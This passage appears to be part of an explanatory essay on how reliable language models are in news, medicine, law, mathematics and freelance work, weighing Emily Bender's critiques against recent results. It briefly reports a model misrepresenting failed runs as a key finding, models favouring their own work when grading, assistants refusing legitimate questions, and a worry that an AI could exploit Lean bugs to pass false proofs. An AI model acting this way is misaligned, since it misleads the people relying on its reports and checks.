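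Kelly and colleagues built their exam around mistakes that models were making in the spring, and by November the best models got nearly all the questions right on a single try. They keep 432 of the questions private, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. The result supports the view that the remaining gaps are closing, but it does not show how fast, because a single mistake by the weakest of the five models was enough for a question to qualify.

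### How well people do

People also make mistakes on such tests. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, five people each answered 300 questions and scored between 84 and 87 percent. A model that scored 100 percent would agree with the answer key more closely than people do, perhaps because it understood the scenes better or because it had learned how the test's designers think.

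Sugawara and Tsugita point out that people can fail tests of whether they are human. In the Loebner competition, a yearly version of the Turing test, judges mistook one person for a machine because the person wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people can complete, which is a lower standard than getting them right every time. Someone who made a careless mistake on one question in a hundred, at random, would get sixteen in a row right about 85 percent of the time (0.99¹⁶). That is almost exactly the average of the five best models, but each model's mistakes are concentrated in a few families, where it is likely to fail again, rather than spread across all of them as the person's would be.

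## How reliable are the models when people ask them for information?

The questions in an exam such as Google's *Humanity's First Exam* contain everything a model needs to answer them, and the examiners know the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain or a court case may not know which details to mention, and often can't tell whether the answer is right. Bender has written about both problems, and her practical advice is mainly about checking answers.

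### When Bender would accept synthetic text

Bender (2023), in the talk *ChatGP-why*, asked when, if ever, synthetic text is "safe, appropriate, and desirable". Synthetic text is her term for what language models write. Her slides set these conditions:

- Only the form of the language matters, or someone can check the content thoroughly and efficiently.
- The fluency of the text will not mislead anyone.
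- Someone can find and filter out prejudice and hateful content.
- The text does not have to be original.
- The developer treated its workers fairly and did not steal its data.

She also wants documentation of the training data, thorough tests for the particular use, software that does not change without users' knowledge, a clear label on the text, and a person or organisation accountable for it.

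A few uses might qualify, such as conversation practice for language learners, characters in a computer game, help with short emails, and finding the name of something from a description. Someone who describes the plastic tip of a shoelace and gets the word "aglet" can look it up in seconds. Bender still asks whether such uses justify the environmental and social harm.

The condition about workers and data has nothing to do with reliability. Given Bender's view of how companies collected their text, it would probably rule out most commercial chatbots even if they never made a mistake. The condition about checking is easier to test. Suppose a task takes w minutes by hand and checking a model's answer takes c minutes. The answer is wrong with probability e, and then the person has to do the task by hand after all. Leaving aside the time it takes to ask, the model saves time only if

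c + e·w < w, which means c < (1 − e)·w

If a task takes 30 minutes to do by hand and a model gets it right 90 percent of the time, using the model saves time on average only if checking its answer takes less than 27 minutes. If the model is right 99 percent of the time, that limit rises only to 29.7 minutes. So for someone who checks everything, how long checking takes usually matters more than the error rate. A doctor who can't read Vietnamese can't check a Vietnamese translation, however good the model is.

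Two months later, at a children's hospital in Toronto, Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, added privacy to the list and judged a range of medical uses. These are some of them:

| Use | Can the user verify accuracy? | Can the user reduce bias? | Does the user have time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor: automatic transcription | Yes | Yes | Unsure |
| Doctor: translation | No | No | No |
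| Doctor: describing test results | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doctor: discharge summaries | Yes | Yes | Unsure |
| Patient: medical questions | No | No | (blank) |
| Patient: searching a vetted database | Yes | Yes | (blank) |

Bender concluded that synthetic text is "almost never useful in a high-stakes setting" because checking it takes too much time and expertise. She was more favourable to software that helps patients search information somebody has already vetted. Both views are her judgements, not measurements.

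Bender answered "No" to the question of whether people should use language models for search. She wrote that a search system is "arguably more dangerous at 95% accurate than 70%", presumably because people trust the more accurate system more and check it less. In 100 answers, the better system gives 5 wrong ones and the worse system gives 30. If checking always catches a mistake, more mistakes get through with the better system only if people leave more than six times as large a share of its answers unchecked. For that to happen, they would have to check more than five in six of the worse system's answers, which seems unlikely. The claim is more plausible if the better system attracts many more users, or if they trust it with more serious questions.

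### The wrong advice nurse

In March 2020 a friend who needed medical attention texted Bender. The friend was afraid of catching COVID-19 in an emergency room, so Bender searched Google for a 24-hour advice nurse. Google displayed extracts from several websites, including one with a University of Washington phone number. Bender trusted the university and passed the number on. According to UW News (2022), the friend spent a long time on hold, then reached a nurse who couldn't help because the friend had the wrong medical plan.

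The number was real, but in the United States the right number depends on the caller's hospital or insurer. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) uses this example to compare three ways of getting an answer. A human information specialist might well know this and ask which plan the caller has. An ordinary search engine would list several numbers, each with its organisation's name, so the caller might at least notice that the numbers belong to different plans. Shah and Bender expected a chatbot to give one number, which might not be real.

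Shah and Bender connect this to the octopus paper. Many web pages tell readers that "you" can call at any hour. Each writer means only the patients of one hospital or the members of one plan, but the sentence doesn't include that restriction. A model that learned from such sentences would repeat the "you" without it. They thought a chatbot would need "science-fiction level advances in technology" to replace the human specialist here.

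That was too pessimistic. Current chatbots can ask which plan someone has, and developers can reward them during post-training for asking. But the example does show that an accurate answer can be useless. Google had copied the number from a website rather than inventing it, but showed it without enough context.

Shah and Bender also argue that people use search for much more than looking up facts. They rely on a scheme by Nicholas Belkin and colleagues with four either-or distinctions, such as whether people want to pick something or learn about a subject, which together give 16 search strategies. Shah and Bender accept that a chatbot can help someone find a known item, but think it is a poor choice for a tenant who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The web offers government agencies, charities and predatory companies, and a single blended answer hides that range. A direct answer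 can also rest on a false assumption in the question. In 2021, Google should have challenged the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" but instead answered with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak.

Ordinary search engines have a problem too, because a list of results helps only people who compare them. Shah told UW News that most people don't know how to do their own research and click on whatever confirms their biases. Shah and Bender's later paper, *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), cites evidence in favour of conversation. In a study of 89 adults, a conversational agent guided some people's searches for health information. Among those with low health literacy, 33 percent found a clinical trial that met certain criteria with the agent's help, while none did with the search engine alone. The paper also warns that generated answers make it harder for users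 to direct a search, question the results and find alternatives.

### Are language models like research assistants?

Bender took a similar position on scientific research. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), published in PNAS, collected essays by four groups, and each group then replied to the others. Bender, writing with Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, argued that a language model captures how word forms are distributed in texts, not the information people get from reading them. They thought language models might be adequate for transcription, grammar checking and translation, including writing code. For most other scientific work they expected smaller tools, each built for one task, to perform better and be easier to interpret. That forecast has done badly in mathematics, where general-purpose language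 models now produce important new proofs.

Their criticism of machine-written literature reviews is stronger. They wrote that a language model produces a claim and then predicts which citations might go with similar text, whereas a careful scholar reads a paper and then reports what it found. Even a real citation is therefore not the source of the model's claim. This is true of a model working without documents. Many current systems search first and give the model the documents they find, so the claim can come from the cited source, although tests on news and law show that the claim often doesn't match it.

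Eric Schulz and his co-authors compared language models to knowledgeable research assistants, who can do phenomenal work but make mistakes. They said their labs' drafts, code and summaries had improved since they began using the models. GPT-4 wrote the first draft of their essay from meeting notes. In their reply to Bender's group, they objected that describing the models as word distributions leaves out post-training, without which the output is "rather uninspiring". They also argued that one general tool saves people the time of building and learning many specialized ones.

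But Schulz's group also reported that, while revising a paper, they could no longer reproduce their own results with a commercial model, probably because the provider had changed it. Bender's conditions are meant to prevent this kind of failure. The group recommended open models that researchers can run themselves.

Bender's group replied that people, unlike tools, can take responsibility for their mistakes and learn from them. They did not ask for new rules because they thought existing ones already covered the bad uses, such as replacing human participants with a model, which amounts to fabricating data. They also counted machine-written first drafts as plagiarism, because nobody can tell where any particular string came from. That goes too far, since many ordinary sentences written by people have no identifiable source either.

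The other groups took positions in between. Marco Marelli and his co-authors agreed that models are tools, not collaborators, but thought they could help researchers who are not native English speakers. They warned that a ban would lead people to use the models secretly, and pointed out that specialised tools make mistakes too. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman were willing to let AI take over much scientific work as it improves, but wanted people to choose the problems and insisted that human understanding remain a goal.

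Bender's group also said they knew of no published studies of how much effort researchers need to check a model's output, or how accurately they check it under pressure. The effort of checking is c in the formula above. Without a measurement of c, Schulz's group could not show how much time the models save, nor could Bender's group show that checking cancels out the saving.

### News

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. Reuters (2025) reports that 81 percent had a problem of some kind, including minor ones.

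The EBU (2025) found significant issues in 45 percent of the answers, though not all of those answers were false. The most common issue was sourcing, with 31 percent of answers giving no source, a misleading one or the wrong one. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20 percent.

Gemini also raised the average a lot. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the published figures imply the following averages for the other three:

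| Significant issue | All four | Gemini | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 76% | about 35% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 72% | about 17% |

A user's choice of assistant made a big difference in mid-2025. Even the better ones had a significant issue in about a third of their answers, and the EBU and BBC concluded in their full report that assistants were "still not a reliable way to access and consume news".

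The assistants had improved quickly, though. An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51 percent of answers to questions about BBC news. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives the comparable figure from the later study as 37 percent. The assistants have changed a great deal since the later study.

The results on sourcing support Shah and Bender's 2022 warning that nothing in Google's proposed systems would ensure a reliable link between an answer and the source it cited. Still, a citation lets readers open the article and check the answer. The journalists also worked for organisations with a stake in whether assistants replace their websites, and the headline figures include no comparison with people who used ordinary search to find the same news.

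A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists some problems that have little to do with facts: answers that change too much with the wording of the question, refusals to answer legitimate questions, and an over-confident tone.

### Medicine

In her Toronto talk, Bender cited a 2023 study in which Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each. One question was how to calculate eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys work. Older formulas for it included a correction for race that doctors have since abandoned. All four chatbots gave some answers that relied on discredited ideas about race. That is a good reason to check such answers, but it is weak evidence about the models people use now.

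Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a trial that separates what a model can do alone from what people can do with it. Nature Medicine published it in 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with symptoms, and 1,298 members of the British public had to say what might be wrong and what to do, with choices ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

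| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models alone were much better at naming a condition than at judging its urgency, though urgency may matter more to someone deciding whether to go to hospital.

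Much of the loss happened in conversation. Bean and colleagues examined a sample of 30 conversations, and in 16 the user's first message left out some of the relevant information. This is the advice nurse problem again. Users did not know which details mattered, and the models did not ask enough questions to find out. But users were also responsible for part of the gap. In most conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but many users left it out of their final answer.

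In one case, a small difference in wording led to dangerous advice. Two people sent a model very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received advice to get emergency care.

The trial's results partly support Bender and partly support her critics. A model that is right 95 percent of the time when it has the full description is not right "by chance", as she has put it. But she was right to warn that a direct answer can fail a person who does not know what to ask. The opposite advice about the haemorrhage also fits Mooney's description of models as surprisingly smart and surprisingly stupid.

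The participants were not ill, and all three models date from 2024, so these percentages do not apply to current chatbots. The gap between how well a model does when tested alone and how well people do when using it is likely to last longer. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do, so a newer model's high score on a medical exam doesn't show that the gap has closed.

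Doctors had a similar difficulty in a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference sources. The median scores were 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. So medical training was not enough for the doctors to benefit from a model that outscored them.

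Other researchers got better results with software that gave advice without being asked. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. A program built on GPT-4o read the clinicians' notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes. Clinicians with the program made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI was studying its own product, and the researchers found no clear difference in how patients fared. Still, the study suggests why the Oxford participants did badly. In Nairobi the model had a trained clinician's notes, and the clinician could judge whether its warnings made sense.

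### Law

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. By Bender's conditions this should have been one of the safer uses, because anyone with access to a legal database can normally check a citation easily, but the lawyers did not do so. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of court cases from around the world that involved such invented material.

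People usually call such inventions hallucinations. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with education researchers, Bender objects to the word because a hallucination is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. She also finds it disrespectful to make light of a symptom of mental illness. Her third objection, which is more relevant to reliability, is that the word suggests the model is trying to tell the truth and occasionally slips, when it is producing likely words whether its answer is true or false. She is right that true and false answers can come from the same process, but users still need to know how often each occurs.

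In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested the reliability of legal research tools that search a database before answering. They asked more than 200 questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33 percent. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43 percent. Searching helped a lot, but the tools still hallucinated far too often to support some companies' claims that they had eliminated the problem.

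A lawyer can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but finding out that a real case doesn't support the argument takes much longer, because the lawyer has to read it. So a tool that makes fewer errors can also make errors that take longer to find.

These tools have improved, and lawyers make mistakes too. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without AI. The four AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. This is good evidence that the products can be useful for a first answer, but weaker evidence about a finished court filing, where one false citation can matter more than the average quality of the research.

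### A false intelligence report

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) described for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

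CNN's sources said that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. In one source's judgement, the episode "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the military did not respond to its questions.

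If the account is right, the search for information went wrong at the first step, and the second step made the error harder to notice. Intelligence officers expect a report in the standard format to reflect an analyst's work, and this one apparently looked like any other. Bender warns about this kind of misleading fluency. The clear label she wants on synthetic text would have taken very little effort to add here, and it might have prompted someone to check the intelligence before the aircraft took off.

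## How reliable are the models at work that can be checked?

A system that is often wrong can still give dependable results if something catches its mistakes before anyone relies on them. A programmer can test a program by running it, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof written in a suitable language. An officer who receives an intelligence report can't run it on a computer to see whether it is true.

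### Ten attempts and a checker

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30 percent of the time, and makes ten independent attempts at one of them. A perfect checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, so the system comes up empty only if all ten attempts are wrong. Its chance of success is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

In the other 3 percent of cases the user gets no answer, which is usually much better than a wrong one. Without the checker, the user has about three right answers and seven wrong ones, and no way to tell them apart. Picking one at random will be right 30 percent of the time, the same as if the model had tried once. Taking the most common answer can help, but not if the model keeps making the same mistake.

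Many real checkers let some mistakes through. Say a checker accepts every right answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones. How far one can trust an accepted answer then depends on how hard the problem is for the model:

| Success rate per attempt | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05), or about 90% |
| 1% | 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17% |

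So a checker that is good enough for routine work may be nearly useless on very hard problems, where wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones. Software tests usually have this weakness, like the one that accepted a program that squared numbers instead of doubling them, because it checked only the number 2.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model's mistakes tend to cluster. If the model has no chance of solving a particular problem, making a thousand attempts instead of one won't help.

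### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a computer language for writing proofs. The author has to spell out every definition and inference, and Lean checks each step, as Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* explains. Unlike a software test, a proof that passes covers every case the theorem is about.

Lean, a program that checks proofs, suits language models well because they tend to skip steps. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years promoting Lean, told Fortune (2026) in July that models bridge gaps in a proof with plausible-sounding filler, and that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. When a model has to write in Lean, filler mostly wastes time, since the program rejects it.

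*AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a strategy and Lean verifies each step. The system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In Google's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs that look for better solutions, and another program scores the results. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

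They also found that AlphaEvolve did better when they encouraged the language model with phrases such as "You can do this", and they don't know why. Such sensitivity to wording would be worrying in a chatbot that gives medical advice. In AlphaEvolve, it affected how often the system found a good solution, but bad solutions still got bad scores.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A hundred points spaced one unit apart in a row give 99 such pairs, and a 10-by-10 grid gives 180. Cleverer arrangements do better, but Erdős thought the number could never exceed

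n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a positive constant. As n grows, the fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so this limit grows only slightly faster than n itself. The model showed that some arrangements beat it, using ideas from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics that seems to have little to do with points on a page. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who said that such models can have "original ingenious ideas", though the quotation comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

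Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). People can check one important result this way, but checking hundreds at once is much harder.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that month that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. Such a low rate is acceptable if someone can tell which attempts worked.

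OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. That is 0.4 percent of the 722, but it is only a minimum error rate because other errors may take longer than a day to find. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of the results, the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help, and had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to piece together claims scattered across it.

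That paper came with Lean code, so its correctness did not depend on her being able to read it. About 45 percent of the papers did, according to the Xena Project's *... and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which leaves roughly 400 that people have to check in the ordinary way. By 20 November, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, pointed out. The comparison is not quite fair, since the results that are easiest to put into Lean may also be the safest. (His title is a joke about Bender's phrase. So many readers took it as an insult to the models that he had to add a note.)

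### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is in its simplest form the claim that the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime. Up to a million, that rule gives about 78,630 primes, and there are actually 78,498. The difference of about 130 is well within the hypothesis's margin of error, which is roughly the square root of n, or 1,000 in this case. The difficulty was to prove that the error stays within that margin however large n gets.

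In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns where points called "zeros" lie. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude failed but made progress on a related problem, raising the proven share of zeros that lie where Riemann expected from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had developed with Claude over several months. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

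People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. This one took about a day to confirm. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
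2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not some similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs in different programming languages accepted it.

A computer can do most of this, but someone has to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That is feasible because the statement is short, and nobody has to read the 17 million lines. Very little other work has requirements that can be stated so briefly. A client who orders a building design, for example, cannot write down in a few lines everything that would make it acceptable.

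Aaronson warns that Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against this by using several checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make a different complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should let mathematicians see for themselves why a theorem is true, without having to trust anyone. Nobody can yet do that with the AI's proof, which is a serious loss for mathematics but no reason to doubt the result. As they acknowledge, the proofs that people write often have gaps and small mistakes.

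### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using tools, on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good.

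When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent by July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Despite this improvement, Claude Fable 5.2 still did worse than the professional on most projects.

The same announcement reports that the model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours. Few people could do that, yet the model failed at the kind of work thousands of freelancers do. Feedback is probably part of the explanation. An agent working in Lean can find out within moments that a step is wrong, but an agent designing a product logo gets no such signal before the client sees the logo.

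Some failures on freelance projects are easy to catch. A simple program can often detect a missing file, but detecting an ugly animation usually requires looking at it. According to a reader's comment on a post by the research group Epoch AI, 35.7 percent of the failures when the index was new involved incomplete or malformed work, and 45.6 percent involved work below a professional standard.

### Work inside two organisations

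In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI employees' tasks and graded the work against the standard they expect of staff. The best models met 65 percent of the requirements, which they count as a failure because they would have sent back such work from a person. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphics, Claude Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean one. But the group had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because the model now usually gets it right first time.

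Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a second round three weeks later, none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes models less suitable as checkers where no program like Lean exists, because a checker with that preference will approve its own mistakes.

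*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's study of its own researchers' use of agents, estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that delivers models to users.

People can find out whether code is bad by running it, but the low figure for code shows that models are not necessarily good at work that can be checked. If a task takes three hours by hand and the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time, trying the agent first saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than about 83 minutes (0.46 × 180). At a 25 percent success rate, the limit is 45 minutes.

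### How much do the other components explain?

Bender replies to successes like these that products contain components other than the language model. The Riemann proof supports her point. Lean checked the proof, and Mathlib supplied more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written over many years. Alpöge guided the work for months. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) thinks current AI could not have produced the proof without Alpöge, and compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which did not lead to much outside chess.

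People can trust the proof because of the checker, but the checker doesn't account for how the proof was found. In the example of the ten attempts, the checker raises the success rate from 30 to 97 percent, but a model that is never right would stay at zero however many times it tried. Random guessing would also fail, because a proof with 50 steps and 100 possible choices at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, far too many for any computer to go through. Something has to propose steps that are likely to work, and in these systems the language model does much of that.

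Alpöge's contribution is harder to judge. Claude failed at the same problem in August and succeeded with his guidance by November, but the model version may also have changed. OpenAI's October results came mostly from single prompts, so models can solve some open problems with very little human direction, but we don't know whether they could have solved this one that way.

On freelance work, too, components other than the model account for some of the progress. The Center for AI Safety used a better harness around the model when it tested Fable 5 and two others in 2026. The choice of model still clearly mattered, since Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3. Running last year's models with the new harness would show how much the harness adds.

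So Bender's point explains a good deal of why the models are reliable in mathematics, but much less of why they can find proofs. None of these results tests her argument about form, because the models had post-training.

Marcus also argues that success in mathematics won't carry over to fields such as medicine or business, where answers are hard to verify formally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, draws a far more alarming conclusion from the same proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky says the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Both think AI's success depends on whether its work can be tested, but they disagree about how much important work can be. Marcus is right that most of it has nothing like Lean, though the freelance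 scores have risen quickly anyway.

### Mooney's forecast

In the spring of 2024 Mooney said in *Decoding AI's History and Future with Dr. Raymond Mooney* that the models' limitations were becoming "less and less and less prominent, but they're still there". The figures for paid and professional work support both halves of the sentence:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects done at least as well as by a professional, best model | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
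| Epoch AI's staff requirements met, best model | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours, completed without help | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |

These success rates don't show whether the remaining mistakes are still the kind Mooney called stupid. At least one in Epoch's October test was. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

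Mooney recalled that computers also made stupid mistakes in the 1980s, when one wrong hand-written rule could cause them and the programmer had to go back and correct that rule. Nobody can fix a language model that way, because it has no written rules to correct. In this case, someone at Epoch had to notice that the experiment itself was wrong.

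## Does unreliability show a lack of understanding?

A mistake is not enough to show a lack of understanding. Tired researchers misread their own results, and their colleagues don't conclude that they never understood research. Likewise, GPT-6 Astra's mistake at Epoch doesn't by itself show that the model had not understood the experiment. The same is true of the invented court cases and miscounted coffee mugs that people take as signs that models lack understanding.

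### Four combinations

A system may or may not understand, and it may or may not be reliable:

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Understands | A calculator, in a very limited sense | A careless expert |
| Does not understand | Ned Block's giant lookup table | A system that guesses |

Bender (2024), in *Meaning making with artificial agents, synthetic media, and pollution*, asks which machines can recognise what a person wants to communicate. She says that a "No parking" sign and ChatGPT can't, but that a calculator can to a limited extent, because someone who types "7 × 8" wants to know the answer. So by Bender and Koller's definition, a calculator understands a tiny range of requests, and it answers them almost perfectly. Anyone who finds this too generous can use a careful expert as the example of reliable understanding instead.

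The careless expert might be a pharmacist who knows the right dose but misplaces a decimal point at the end of a long shift. The system that guesses might be a program that answers every yes-or-no question at random.

The philosopher Ned Block described the lookup table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers records every one in which the second party's replies are sensible. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that start with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, it finds the conversations that start with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine would pass any one-hour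 test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of all its clever replies in advance.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. He assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had considered one objection about behaviour, that the machine would have nothing sensible to say about recent news, and answered that an intelligent castaway wouldn't either.

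Block's argument succeeds against the definition, but it is weaker against treating reliability as evidence of understanding. A real machine could not store all those conversations, so it would have to compute its replies, as a language model does when given new text. Computing replies may still not amount to understanding in Bender's sense.

Block also thought that an intelligent being could perform badly, for example because it was paralysed or pretending to be stupid. This is why the definition he attacks refers to a *capacity* to reply sensibly, whether or not the system uses it. The careless pharmacist had the capacity but failed to use it.

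### Where Bender and Mooney stand

Jared Moore's 2022 paper, *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, describes three views of understanding. On the first, understanding is an absolute mapping between form and meaning. On the second, it is reliable communication. On the third, which Moore prefers, a listener understands by reproducing an internal representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended. On this view, someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood.

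Moore holds that reliability is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, that the right representation is sufficient, and that the mapping is neither necessary nor sufficient. If reliability is necessary, unreliability does show a lack of understanding. But taken strictly, these claims imply that everyone with the right representation is reliable, and the pharmacist is a counterexample. Moore could reply that understanding happens on particular occasions, and that the pharmacist usually reproduces the right representation but failed to do so this time. A single mistake would then show very little about what someone can understand in general.

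Moore assigns Bender and Koller to the mapping view, presumably because they define meaning as a relation between expressions and intents. They fit this view only loosely. Moore writes that people who hold it often imply that humans have special access to meaning, but acknowledges in a footnote that Bender and Koller allow a model to get meaning from images. Still, the classification helps show that Bender bases her conclusion on a model's training data and uses its mistakes as illustrations. She could say that a system trained only on form did not understand even if it answered every question correctly.

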